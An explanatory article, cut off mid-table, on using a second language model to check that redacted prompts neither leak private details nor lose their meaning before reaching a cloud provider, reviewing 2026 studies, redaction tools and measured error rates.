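# Checking a redacted prompt with a second language model before it is sent

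## What the check is for and where it sits

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model. The strongest models run on their providers' servers, so a prompt to one of them has to leave the user's machines. People who handle medical, legal or commercial secrets often remove the private details before sending a prompt. Researchers call this step redaction, sanitisation or de-identification, and the program or model that does it is the redactor.

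Redactors make mistakes, so some research systems use a second language model, the verifier, to compare the redacted prompt with the original before anything is sent. The verifier checks for remaining private information and for meaning loss, a change that alters the request or leads to a worse answer. This comparison should happen inside the trust boundary, the line around the machines that the user trusts with the original prompt. The destination model, the service that will answer the prompt, is outside that boundary.

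*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that shows why neither task is trivial. A user writes that they are 67, had a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) fitted in the cardiology department of XX Hospital three months ago and take aspirin daily, and asks for advice on exercise after the procedure. XX stands for the hospital's real name. The message has no identifiers (details that point to a person by themselves, such as a name or patient number), but it has several quasi-identifiers, which are harmless alone but can identify someone in combination. According to Hu and colleagues, the age, hospital, surgery and medicine together uniquely identify the patient. That is probably too strong for a large heart centre, which may fit stents in several 67-year-olds in a month, but narrowing the search to a few patients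 is still a privacy problem.

### The provider as adversary

Providers store prompts, and other people can end up reading them. *Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 2024 privacy policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic and found that all three companies collected what users typed. It also describes how AOL released 20 million search queries for research in 2006, and people worked out who had typed some of them. A contract that promises deletion after 30 days does not guarantee it, because litigation has already forced OpenAI to suspend its normal deletion and keep its logs, as *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) points out. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Chats May Not Stay Private* (2026) counts at least 12 criminal and civil cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions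 Of Private Chats* describes a suit in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's defence in a privacy suit that its terms "expressly inform users" that third parties may receive their prompts.

Other ways to keep a prompt private each have a drawback. A small local model keeps the prompt on the user's own device but reasons less well. Cryptographic methods give strong guarantees, but Hu and colleagues note that they are slow and costly to deploy. The provider could redact the prompt itself, but it would receive the original first.

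Most work on redaction assumes what computer security calls an "honest but curious" adversary, here a provider that answers the prompt faithfully but may log and analyse whatever it receives. In *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the provider has the redacted prompt, its own response and the published description of the redaction method, but not the original prompt or the table that links placeholders to real values. It can still attempt two kinds of attack. In a recovery attack, it reconstructs a hidden value exactly, such as the hospital's name. In an attribute inference attack, it works out what kind of private fact was removed, without the exact value. Grötzner and Tippe also give their adversary public sources, such as LinkedIn and commercial registers, but not police records or other closed databases.

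Gu and colleagues leave out attacks that use records about the particular user. This exclusion matters in practice because a provider often has the user's account name and payment card. Someone who asks about their own heart while logged in gains little from hiding their age. Redaction protects more when the details concern a patient, a client or an employer, or when many people send prompts through one company account.

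### Redactors and the edits they make

Redactors use three kinds of tools, often in combination. Pattern rules catch details with a fixed shape, such as e-mail addresses and card numbers. Trained detectors are small neural networks that label words in context as names, places or account numbers. Language models can also rewrite the prompt to handle details that have no fixed form. Casper, an early browser extension by Chong and colleagues, used rules and a name detector to remove details, then ran a local language model that warned about sensitive topics. In their example, a user mentions feeling dizzy and nauseous in the mornings "at the 10th week", which reveals a pregnancy without any name or medical term. In the *PAAC* (2026) system, a model on the device proposes what to replace in free text and a mechanical program makes the replacement, so a name the model has caught once stays hidden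 even if the model misses it later.

Redactors use only a few kinds of edit. Deletion removes a detail. A placeholder such as [HOSPITAL_1] stands in for a private value, which the user's machine can restore when the answer returns. PromptGraph restores the value only if the placeholder matches an entry in the private table and passes a consistency check; it leaves a placeholder unresolved if the destination model has altered it. Generalisation replaces an exact value with a vaguer true one, for example "67" with "in their sixties". Some redactors also replace a real value with an invented one. Grötzner and Tippe's redactor, for example, changes "Project Titan" to "Project Atlas".

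These edits don't necessarily hide the purpose of the request. In an example from *Ask Without Telling* (2026), a public-health authority replaces the hospital names, stock levels and priorities in a question about allocation, but the provider can still see what kind of problem the authority is trying to solve. *Ask Without Telling* instead has a local model rewrite the whole task as a different one with the same structure. This hides more, but it also makes it easier to change the meaning by mistake.

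OpenAI released Privacy Filter on April 22, 2026, as a free download small enough to run on a laptop. In a single pass, it labels eight categories of private details: people, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A decoding step then joins the labels into continuous stretches of text. According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), the surrounding system decides whether to mask each detail, replace it or send it to a person for review. No second model checks whether the redacted text still makes sense. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review disputed labels in a benchmark when scoring the filter, but it plays no role when a user redacts a prompt.

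A check on meaning could catch a loss in OpenAI's own demonstration of its filter. The sample e-mail in the announcement concerns a "Q2 rollout" and confirms a product launch on September 18, 2026, but the filter masks the date. A destination model asked to proofread the masked e-mail could not tell the user that the launch date falls outside the second quarter of the calendar year.

Rampart followed in June 2026 from National Design Studio, a US government design team. It takes up 14.7 MB and runs entirely in the browser. Groot and Coristine (2026) write in *Introducing Rampart* that "two readers" look at each message before it goes anywhere. Both are detectors. One is a set of rules for items such as Social Security and card numbers, and the other is a small language model for names and street addresses. Neither is a verifier, because neither compares the redacted message with the original.

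Rampart's developers measured excessive redaction on a test set. National Design Studio's *Rampart* model card reports that the system missed 2,082 of 131,707 private terms and kept 91.69% of the public ones. Most of the lost public terms were parts of street addresses, which Rampart removes on purpose. These averages help someone choose a redactor, but a user cannot tell from them whether the message on the screen has lost something it needed.

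By design, Rampart also does not redact ages, dates and incomes, on the grounds that assistants need them, and it has no label for organisations. Its model card lists indirect identification as out of scope, such as identifying someone from a rare disease and a postcode. Judging by its published labels, Rampart would leave the stent patient's message unchanged. Privacy Filter might do little more, since none of its categories covers an age, an operation or a medicine, and it would redact a hospital only if the model classifies it as a private address.

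### Two opposite errors

A redactor can remove too little or too much, sometimes in the same prompt. Grötzner and Tippe ran Presidio, Microsoft's widely used redaction tool, on 127 test prompts. Presidio combines pattern rules with a trained name detector. One prompt contained Python code and the internal name of a project, OnionAnatomy. Presidio misclassified part of `io.BytesIO`, a standard Python term for handling data in memory, as a web address or a place and changed the term to `<URL>tesIO`, which is not valid code. It also left "Project OnionAnatomy" unredacted, because an internal code name fits no pattern and no category that the detector was trained to find.

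A stricter setting might have caught the project name, but it would probably have damaged more code. A looser one would have damaged less code but missed more sensitive text. Rampart's developers say they set the model's confidence threshold low because they would rather redact too much than too little. Redactors that use language models have the same problem. Grötzner and Tippe's own redactor, which runs on one, kept the code intact and renamed the project DarknetMediaAnalysis. They count this as a success, though the new name makes the project's subject more obvious than the old one did.

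These errors pull against each other, so a single check cannot cover both. If the verifier tests only for leaks, an empty prompt gets the best possible mark. If it tests only for meaning, the untouched original does. Adding the two marks together helps less than one might hope. PromptGraph chooses which pieces of text to hide, the set *S*, by maximising

*F*(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *λL*(*S*)

Here *R*(*S*) is the sum of the privacy scores of the hidden pieces, *L*(*S*) is the total strength of the contextual links that hiding them breaks, and *λ* sets how heavily those links count. This is a sensible way to choose among possible redactions, but it would make a poor test for approval, because a prompt with many well-hidden secrets could score high and still have lost the one link its question depended on.

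Hu and colleagues set separate thresholds for leakage and usefulness. To test for leaks, the evaluating model has only the redacted prompt and general knowledge, much as the provider would. To test usefulness, it answers questions about the task from both the original and redacted prompts, and the system compares the answers. In their comparison of earlier methods, Hu and colleagues find no check for excessive redaction in placeholder tools such as Presidio.

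The stent patient's message shows both errors, and a version that avoids them:

| Redacted prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| "A 67-year-old who received a stent at XX's heart unit about twelve weeks ago takes aspirin every day and wants advice on exercise." | Leaks. The wording is new, but the age, hospital, procedure and date are all still there. |
| "I would like advice on exercise." | Destroys the request. The answer will suit a healthy stranger and could be unsafe for this patient. |
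| "I am in my sixties, had a stent fitted a few months ago and take aspirin daily. I would like advice on exercise after the procedure." | Reasonable. The hospital is gone, the age and date are vaguer, and the medical facts that shape the advice remain. |

The phrase "in my sixties" in the reasonable version is precise enough for general advice, but it would not be if the patient had asked for a target heart rate, which common formulas calculate from exact age. The provider also learns from this version that somebody has a heart condition. Grötzner and Tippe accept that kind of disclosure as long as nobody can tie the condition to a particular person, but a user with stricter needs may not.

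### From the original prompt to a decision

The basic sequence has four steps:

1. The user writes the original prompt on a machine inside the trust boundary.
2. The redactor produces the redacted prompt. Any table that links placeholders to real values stays on that side of the boundary.
3. The verifier compares the redacted prompt with the original and gives separate verdicts on leaks and on meaning.
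4. The system sends the redacted prompt, returns it for repair, or stops it.

Repair means redacting again, with an instruction that names the fault. For the leaking version in the table, the instruction would be to remove the hospital and blur the age and date. For the empty version, it would be to restore the stent and the aspirin. Hu and colleagues cap the number of rounds. If no version passes within the cap, their system sends nothing and gives a person a report on what still leaks. Systems differ in their exact rules for choosing whether to send, repair or stop.

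Some systems check their own output without a separate verifier. Grötzner and Tippe's redactor, for example, finishes by checking its redacted text again for clues that together could still identify someone. This can catch slips, but a model that failed to recognise a secret while redacting may well fail again. Few studies test the whole sequence with a separate verifier, so some of the evidence on how well it works comes from related tasks, such as checking outgoing e-mails or clinical notes.

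The verifier can be wrong in two ways. A false pass occurs when it approves a redacted prompt that still leaks or has lost its meaning. Approving either of the first two versions in the table would be a false pass. Nobody can undo a leak, because the provider already has the text. If the prompt has lost its meaning, the user gets a worse answer and may not notice.

A false block is a redacted prompt that the verifier stops although it was fit to send. The reasonable version would be falsely blocked if the verifier treated "in my sixties" as a failure to preserve "67", or any mention of a stent as a leak. One false block wastes a little time. Many of them amount to over-blocking, which gives people a reason to bypass the check and paste the original into the outside service. Even a fairly careful verifier can produce many false blocks. Suppose a company redacts 1,000 prompts a day and 950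 of them are fit to send. A verifier that wrongly stops one fit prompt in ten will produce 95 false blocks a day, nearly twice the 50 faulty prompts it was there to catch.

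## Finding private values that are still stated or reworded

A redacted prompt can leak a private value by repeating it or by rewording it. The leaking version of the stent patient's message repeats the age, 67, and rewords "three months ago" as "about twelve weeks ago". The check starts from a list of the private values in the original prompt, because the verifier needs that list to catch either kind of leak.

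### The list limits the check

Hu and colleagues build the list with a layered extractor. Pattern rules and a name detector look for identifiers. A local language model looks for quasi-identifiers, then rereads the text for anything it missed. On 480 synthetic prompts, the pattern rules alone found 97.4% of the values with a fixed format but only 46.1% of all identifiers, because names and addresses have no fixed format. The full extractor's recall, the share of private values of every kind that it found, was 95.1%.

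The other 4.9% are never checked because the verifier tests only the values on the list, so an unlisted one can stay in the redacted prompt without changing the verdict. The extractor also lists about two details per prompt that are not private, and the average list is 1.43 times as long as it should be. These extras dilute the leak rate, since one value recovered from a list of seven gives a lower rate than the same value recovered from a list of five.

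Hu and colleagues combine both errors in one bound:

system leakage ≤ (values found ÷ true values) × measured leakage + (1 − recall)

System leakage is the share of the truly private values that leak. Measured leakage is the share of the listed values that the check recovers from the redacted prompt. The proof divides the truly private values into those the extractor found and those it missed. In the worst case every missed value leaks, which adds 1 − recall. The number of found values that leak is at most the number of leaks the check counted over the whole list. That count is the length of the list times the measured leakage, and dividing it by the number of truly private values gives the first term.

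Suppose the stent patient's message has five private values, and the extractor lists four of them plus three harmless words. If the check recovers one of those seven items, measured leakage is 14%. The recovered item may be a private value, and the fifth private value, which the check didn't cover, may also have leaked. Actual leakage would then be two of the five private values, and the formula gives the same result, 7/5 × 1/7 + 1/5 = 40%.

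Hu and colleagues let a prompt pass if measured leakage is at most 5%. With their averages, the bound on leakage is then 1.43 × 0.05 + 0.049, or about 12%. Even if the check recovered nothing, the bound would still be 4.9%. Better questions cannot reduce that 4.9%, because it comes from missing values, which no question covers.

The 12% is also less reliable than it appears. The recall figure comes from synthetic prompts, and real ones may contain kinds of private details that nobody planned for. For quasi-identifiers, recall has no fixed meaning, because a detail that identifies someone to one reader may not identify them to another. The proof also assumes that a listed value has leaked only if the check recovers it, which Hu and colleagues' later tests contradicted.

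A longer list would help. Hu and colleagues tried to extend theirs by writing extraction rules based on 55 values that their extractor had missed, including 28 incomes, 7 addresses and 6 other amounts of money. Recall on quasi-identifiers rose only from 92.8% to 94.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. Using several models looks more promising. When three models listed the private values in the same prompts, any two lists shared between 79% and 85% of their combined values, so a second model would usually add some values. The evaluation of *PAAC* pools lists from three models, but the system itself does not do this when it runs. Pooling also adds false entries, which raise the first term of the bound.

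The list matters even more if the redactor also uses it, because any value missing from it gets past both the redactor and the verifier. A separate list made by a different model would at least have different gaps.

Some kinds of private value are much harder to find than others. The best breakdown comes from a related task, checking messages between AI agents that work together. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) describes a system that detects private values in such messages and changes those the recipient has no right to see. Before tuning, its rules and trained detectors found 85.0% of names, addresses and similar values, 65.1% of values with a set format, such as account numbers and dates of birth, and 36.0% of contextual values, such as diagnoses and legal strategies. A language model added as another layer recognised 39 of 40 private values in a small test,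 but in the full evaluation 55.7% of the contextual values still reached agents that should not have had them.

Recall also depends on the layout of the text. For values with a set format, it was 85.3% in ordinary messages but 39.2% in the structured arguments that agents pass to software tools. It may also be lower when a user pastes a table or a configuration file into a prompt.

### Three ways of looking

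A verifier with a list of private values can search for them in several ways. The table shows three of these methods applied to the leaking version of the stent patient's message, "A 67-year-old who received a stent at XX's heart unit about twelve weeks ago takes aspirin every day and wants advice on exercise." The values to hide are "67", "XX Hospital" and "three months ago".

| Method | How it works | Result on the leaking version |
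|---|---|---|
| Exact string matching | A program searches the redacted prompt for each listed value, character by character. | Finds "67". Misses the hospital and the date, because the wording has changed. |
| Probes | A model that has only the redacted prompt answers a question about each value, such as "Which hospital treated this person?" | Can find all three, provided that the model answers. |
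| Listing | A model lists every concrete personal value in the redacted prompt, and the system compares its answer with the private list. | Can find all three, provided that the comparison allows for rewording. |

String matching takes very little compute and always gives the same result, but it compares only the literal characters. A search for "three months" misses "3 months", and a search for "67" wrongly matches "1967". Converting numbers, dates and capitalization to a standard form first solves some of these problems, but it doesn't catch rewordings such as "heart unit" for "cardiology ward".

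Probes test whether a reader can recover a private value, however it is worded. Listing requires the model only to read the prompt and report what is there, without playing an attacker or working out anyone's identity.

*Need to Know* (2026) requires a stricter kind of listing from the language model that scores rewritten queries. For each leak, the model must copy the exact words from the rewritten query, identify the private content they came from and give a short reason. It leaves the quotation empty if the leak comes from a combination of details. Quotations make the verdict easier to check because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words are in the text, but they do not help with leaks that the model never lists.

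### What a clean set of probes proves

A probe counts as a hit if the model's answer matches the private value. Under strict grading, "67" is a hit for an age of 67, but "in their sixties" is not. The hit rate is the share of probes that are hits, averaged over the values on the list.

A hit rate of zero means little after a handful of questions. In an early trial, Hu and colleagues asked only five or six per prompt and found that no prompt could ever pass their 5% threshold, however clean it was. The reason is their use of a Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fits a small number of trials. The system compares the top of the 95% range with the threshold. When there are no hits in *n* probes, the top of the range is

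3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

| Probes without a hit | Highest hit rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 75 | 4.9% |

This is why the full system asks at least 75 questions per prompt. With five values on the list, it asks about each one 15 times. The rule is stricter than "at most 5%" suggests, because a single hit in 75 questions raises the top of the range to 7.2%, and the prompt fails. The system would have to ask 110 questions before it could accept one hit.

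The interval accounts only for random variation. It treats the 75 answers as independent, but 15 answers to the same question about the same text are not. If a model declines to name the hospital once, it will probably decline the other 14 times too, and the repetition makes this consistent failure look like strong evidence that the text doesn't reveal the hospital.

A clean result also depends on which questions the verifier asked. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets in language models and ran every prompt in a fixed set of 4,096. They found 30 combinations of model and secret that leaked on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41% of those cases. No hits in 256 trials gives a valid Wilson interval, which suggests that fewer than 1.5% of the prompts leak,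 but 1.5% of 4,096 is about 60 prompts, and an attacker needs only one. Extracting a secret from a model is a different task from finding one in a redacted prompt, but a verifier's probes are also a small sample of what a reader might ask.

In a related result, Hu and colleagues prove that a high hit rate means the redacted prompt reveals at least a certain amount about a value, but a low hit rate does not limit how much it reveals. For example, an attribute with 100 equally likely values holds about 6.64 bits of information. At a hit rate of 5%, their theorem guarantees only that the text reveals at least 0.06 bits, so a better reader might still recover the value completely.

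Wrong answers need care too. A model may guess a value that has only two or three options, so a fair score compares its answer with what it would have said without the text. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, use the score

(*p* − *π*) / (1 − *π*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the true value after reading the text, and *π* is the probability it gives without the text. They count negative results as zero. If a model gives someone's true sex a probability of 50% without the text and 75% with it, the score is 0.5.

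The researchers then showed how to fool this score. In medical case descriptions, they replaced every word that revealed a person's sex with its opposite, such as "she" for "he" and "husband" for "wife". This misled the model in 74% of cases, and the swapped texts scored as more private than texts with those words removed. But when the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25% to 77%. A provider that knows how a redactor works could likewise work out the original values, unless the replacements were random. Probes that count only correct answers would find no leak in a prompt whose values had all been changed by a simple, reversible rule.

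### The audit of 160 redacted prompts

The most useful test of the probes was a plain text search. Hu and colleagues ran their redactor and verifier on 160 test prompts, and 70 passed with at least 75 probes each. They then searched the final texts for the original private values. At least one value remained word for word in 159 of the 160 texts, with an average of 3.01 values per prompt. At least 69 of the 70 approved prompts were therefore false passes.

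Private values remained in the prompts because the redactor often replaced one mention of a repeated value and left the others. The verifier should have caught the remaining mentions, but its local model found almost nothing. When two stronger outside models answered the probes on the 70 approved prompts, their hit rates were 43% and 49%, far above the 12% suggested by the recall bound. The bound is mathematically sound, but its first term relied on an incorrect local hit rate close to zero.

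The approved prompts even leaked slightly more than the rejected ones, for which the outside models had hit rates of about 40%. A prompt that passed early went through fewer rounds of redaction, so more of its repeated values survived. A verifier that approves too easily does harm in this kind of loop because it ends the redaction too soon.

Hu and colleagues responded by adding a final scrub. Just before the prompt is sent, an ordinary program, without a language model, replaces every remaining occurrence of every listed value. After the scrub, the same two outside models scored no hits on any of the 160 prompts. Each prompt had at least 75 probes, making at least 12,000 in total, and the upper end of the pooled 95% range for the hit rate is below 0.1%.

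That is a good result for literal leakage, but the method nearly guarantees it, because the program deletes a set of strings and the probes then look for the values those strings expressed. A value missing from the list stays in the text, and the probes don't test for it. A listed value that the redactor has reworded also stays, and the probes detect it only if a model can recover the exact original. The scrub can also remove details that the request needs, which makes the prompt considerably less useful. It works well for catching repeated mentions, which were the main fault here, and a company could add it to almost any redactor in an afternoon.

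### The same model with a plainer question

It was still odd that the local model had missed values stated plainly in the text. The probes had asked it to act as an attacker and recover particular facts about the person, and it had mostly answered "unknown". Hu and colleagues took 30 of the approved prompts and changed only the question, asking the model to list every concrete personal value in the text. It listed 99.2% of the values that remained, and the list was complete for 29 of the 30 prompts.

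So the model could read the values but did not give them when the question sounded like an attack. Hu and colleagues do not establish why. Possible reasons include safety training that discourages models from identifying people and caution about questions that seem to call for a guess. They had seen something similar on unredacted prompts, where the local model's hit rate fell from 57% to 50% when they gave it background statistics that should have helped, because it answered "unknown" more often.

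The attack-style probes recovered little more than half of the private values in the unredacted prompts, even though every value was there to read. As a control, a verifier could run its probes on the original prompt before running them on the redacted one. If a probe misses a value in the original, the fault lies in the question or the model, and a miss on the redacted prompt is then little evidence that the value was removed.

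Hu and colleagues next put the listing question into the full system and reran all 160 prompts. The number that passed fell from 70 to 8. The average number of redaction rounds rose from 4.0 to 7.8 because the verifier now found things to repair, but the time per prompt hardly changed. On a separate set of 400 prompts, the pass rate fell from 37.6% to 8.5%.

Not all of the eight prompts that still passed were safe. The outside models found nothing in the two banking prompts, but they scored hits on 32% of the probes for the six legal prompts. The local model had failed to list values such as the name of a law firm and the type of case. These values have an open vocabulary, meaning they can be almost any words, so their form doesn't mark them as private. The final scrub removed them because they were on the list of known values.

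The revision loop explains much of why a method could list 99% of the remaining values in one test and then produce six false passes out of eight in the next. The system keeps revising a prompt until the model has little left to list, so a prompt passes if it is clean or if the model tends to overlook what remains. When nearly every prompt starts out with leaks, prompts with overlooked values can easily outnumber clean ones among those that pass. Anyone who tests a verifier should therefore check the prompts it approved, because its average recall over all prompts can hide this effect.

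Duong and colleagues found that other details of the set-up also matter. They kept the texts fixed and compared pairs of redaction methods to see which left less private information. Using a different family of model to answer the questions changed 124 of 504 verdicts, and reordering the multiple-choice options changed about 5%. Only 5 of the 124 changes reversed which method came out ahead. In the others, a clear difference became unclear, or an unclear one became clear. These results are more reassuring for ranking redaction methods than for using a verifier, which has to judge a single prompt against a fixed threshold.

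### Reworded values

String matching can guarantee only that a listed value's original wording is gone. How much it misses depends on the text. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) examined 200 labelled outputs from systems of AI agents, 100 of which disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching caught 88 of those 100 and missed the 12 that paraphrased or compressed the content.

The share of reworded values is likely to vary with the redactor. Deletion and placeholders leave little room for paraphrase, while a language model that rewrites the whole prompt can produce a lot of it. Rewriting does not reliably remove the literal values either, and the new wording around them can make a prompt look more thoroughly redacted than it is. In the tests reported in *PAAC*, an earlier system that paraphrased entire queries on the user's device left more than 85% of the listed values in place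 word for word.

To catch rewording, a verifier needs a model that compares meanings. This model, called a judge, usually gives a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the text conveys a private value, and the system counts any score above a set threshold as a leak. The best measurements again come from studies of agents. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test collection for leaks between agents, and *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of how agents hand over work, both checked a judge against labelled examples, as did Ogundoyin and Ikram.

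| Study | What the judge assessed | Private facts it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and Ikram | Agent output in which rules had found no match | 6% at a threshold of 0.50, 19% at 0.72 |
| *AgentLeak* | Agent output in English | 7.4% at a threshold of 0.72 |
| *Facts Without Rules* | Output after one agent had handed work to another | 2.2% to 5.1%, depending on the model |

These results are good, and much better than string matching could achieve on reworded text, but they depend on the threshold. At the *AgentLeak* threshold, which Ogundoyin and Ikram first considered, their judge missed 6 of the 32 leaks in their own data. At 0.50 it missed 2, and it raised three false alarms at either setting. Because the sample is small, 2 misses out of 32 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 20%, by the same Wilson calculation as before. A company that borrows a published threshold should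 test it on its own prompts first.

A small judge may make mistakes even when there is nothing to decode. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) used a local model with three billion parameters to judge whether 20 texts still identified a particular person or organisation through their context. As a baseline, it also tested the model on the unredacted texts. The model flagged 95% of these, which means it did not flag one. Either the model was wrong or that text never identified anyone. Twenty texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the baseline is worth copying.

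Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) tested a complete checking process on outgoing e-mails in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*. They gave an AI agent 149 tasks that required it to read private files and write to someone. A second model checked each draft, sent faulty ones back for repair and blocked any that never passed. The researchers then looked for private items that were stated exactly, closely paraphrased or strongly implied in the final e-mails, and found at least one in 11.41% of the tasks (17 e-mails). When the requester pushed for exact figures or source records, the share rose to 28.19% (42 e-mails).

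All of those e-mails had got past the checker, so they were false passes. When a local model first rewrote each draft under written instructions about what to keep and what to make vaguer, the rates fell to 4.03% and 18.79%. The figures do not separate paraphrases from exact copies. They may also be too low, because the same model, with different instructions, served as the checker and later looked for leaks, and it could have missed some of the same things both times. On the other hand, the checker had a harder job than a verifier of redacted prompts. It had to decide what a given recipient was allowed to know, whereas a verifier has the original prompt and, usually, a list.

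Ready-made safety filters are no substitute for a judge built for this purpose. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested two, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on answers from 13 models. The filters had to spot content that was sensitive because of its meaning, such as a claim about someone's religion or politics. Their average F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.01 and 0.17 out of 1. The test also covered defamatory and dangerously false statements, so the scores don't measure privacy detection alone. Still, these filters are designed mainly to detect harmful content, and a paraphrased diagnosis is not harmful in that sense.

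### Literal copies that a judge of meaning lets through

Ogundoyin and Ikram found that a model able to recognise a paraphrase can still miss an exact copy. In their system, one model rewrites contextual values, such as a diagnosis, and a judge scores the new version. If the score is too high, the system tries again, up to three times, and then removes the value. When they ran this on the full set of messages, some rewrites that the judge had approved still contained the protected value word for word.

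They added a requirement that a rewrite contain no literal copy of the value, which a program checks by exact matching, in addition to satisfying the judge. This cut the number of changed messages that their detector still flagged from 67 to 7. None of the seven contained a literal copy. In six, the true value was a negative, such as "no criminal history", and the judge had treated any mention of the subject as a disclosure. In the seventh, the judge had given two different verdicts on identical text.

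The judge could also be too strict in other cases. When a rewrite changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", the judge scored it 0.8, above the threshold of 0.50, although the new phrase hides the most sensitive part. In a trial of 35 rewrites, 8 failed all three attempts and ended in removal. Some of those removals probably protected someone, but others would have been false blocks if the system had stopped the message instead.

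String matching and a check of meaning catch different mistakes, so a verifier needs both. String matching should run last, on the exact text to be sent, because a model that rewrites the text afterward can put a private value back. Cai and colleagues enforce this in their e-mail system, which sends only the exact draft that passed inspection and inspects it again after any change.

The backstop uses few resources and is clearly worth having, but it addresses only a small part of the problem. It dealt with 60 faulty rewrites, while 9,657 private values got through in the same evaluation because the detector had never flagged them. Those values made up 95.5% of everything that still leaked, and neither the judge nor the exact match could check them.

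## Finding what a reader could infer from the details that remain

A redacted prompt can pass every check for listed values and still identify someone through its quasi-identifiers. Suppose the stent patient's hospital fits 1,500 stents a year, or about 125 a month, and one patient in 25 is 67. The age, hospital and date then match about five people. If the message also shows that the patient is a woman, and a quarter of stent patients are women, it matches about one. The daily aspirin reduces the number of matches very little, because most people take it after a stent. Removing the hospital helps most, because the other details match patients at every heart centre in the country.

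Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States (cited in Wen and Li, *AgentDoxx*, 2026).

The verifier also has to infer who the text could be about, because string matching and probes for one value at a time cannot find this kind of leak. To do this, Hu and colleagues' system picks out combinations of details that might identify someone and adds a question about whether the text points to a unique person.

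The UK's data protection regulator has a standard for this judgement, the motivated intruder test. The test is whether a competent and determined person could identify the subject using the internet, public records and AI tools. A verifier can apply it by playing the intruder and trying to identify the subject.

### A codebook for the intruder

Grötzner and Tippe turned the test into a codebook for a language model, a set of written definitions and decision rules like those that social scientists give to people who label interviews. The codebook takes its definition of personal data from Article 4 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and its list of especially sensitive data, such as health and political beliefs, from Article 9. Its definition of a trade secret comes from a German statute. For each kind of information, the model must decide whether a detail reveals it alone or only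 through links with other details.

Two IT security experts revised the codebook over four rounds, using 100 prompts kept out of the final test. They read the model's written reasoning as well as its labels, which helped them settle questions such as when a business address is confidential.

The model then works through each prompt in this order:

1. Remove sensitive details that the request does not need.
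2. Replace direct identifiers and confidential names with consistent invented ones.
3. Generalise details that could identify someone in combination.
4. Delete whatever would still leave too small a group of possible subjects.
5. Reread the whole redacted prompt for clues that work together.

The fifth step matters because an edit that obscures one detail well enough can still fail to protect the text as a whole. "A German technical university" is vague on its own, but it may identify someone when combined with a rare subject and a graduation year.

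Grötzner and Tippe express the aim as

minimise Δ(*p*, *p*′) subject to *k*(*p*′) ≥ 5

where *p* is the original prompt, *p*′ is the redacted prompt, Δ is the change in meaning, and *k* is the number of real people or organisations that fit the redacted prompt. In one test prompt, a student had a master's degree from TU Berlin, a final grade of 1.2, which is near the top of the German scale, and a particular national scholarship. The model judged that only one person fitted. It changed the university to "a German technical university" and the grade to "a very good final grade".

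The threshold of five is a convention that Grötzner and Tippe take from research on health data and French rules for official statistics. They note that Hungary's statistical office uses three. A group of five hides only which of its members the prompt describes. If all five are stent patients, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns that the neighbour has heart disease.

The estimate of *k* is less reliable than the formula makes it look, because the model guesses how many people fit from its training data instead of counting them. The estimate also depends on which population the model assumes. Hu and colleagues counted matches in invented populations. When some traits were much more common than others, 17% to 21% of the prompts with quasi-identifiers matched fewer than five people. In large populations with evenly spread traits, the share was between zero and about 5%. Grötzner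 and Tippe compare each prompt with everyone visible in public records, which is the right population for an outside reader, but nobody has a complete list of those people.

### What the codebook caught

Grötzner and Tippe tested the method on the same 127 prompts they gave to Presidio. They took 75 from public collections and generated 25 full of invented private details. The other 27 were difficult cases, including long requests for career advice. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, to apply the codebook because the small local models they tried could not do so reliably.

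To measure what remained, the same model labelled the prompts before and after redaction. It labelled each prompt five times, and the final label was the majority choice. A human expert also labelled the whole test set, and a second expert reviewed the cases where the first expert and the model disagreed.

| Information in the original prompts | Removed with the codebook | Removed by Presidio |
|---|---|---|
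| Trade secrets that only the context reveals | 89.9% | 3.1% |
| Trade secrets stated outright | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Personal data stated outright | 100% | 52.6% |

Presidio cannot recognise a secret from context, which makes the gap in the first row less surprising. The 89.9% figure is more useful. The method removed 81.6% of personal data from the 27 difficult prompts.

These figures come from a redactor rereading its own work, so they don't measure how often a separate verifier would have caught the secrets that remained. The five-run vote is closer to a verifier, because in each run the model reads a finished text and decides whether private information is still there. All five runs agreed on 94.75% of the labels, and three runs would have given the same final label 99.16% of the time. But a model can repeat the same mistake five times, so the comparison with the human expert is better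 evidence of whether the labels are correct.

That comparison uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Question about each prompt | Alpha, original prompts | Disagreements, original prompts | Disagreements, redacted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain any personal data? | 1.00 | 0 | 3 |
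| Does the context reveal personal data? | 0.66 | 14 | 3 |
| Does the context reveal health, beliefs or similar? | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Does the context reveal a trade secret? | 0.50 | 13 | 1 |

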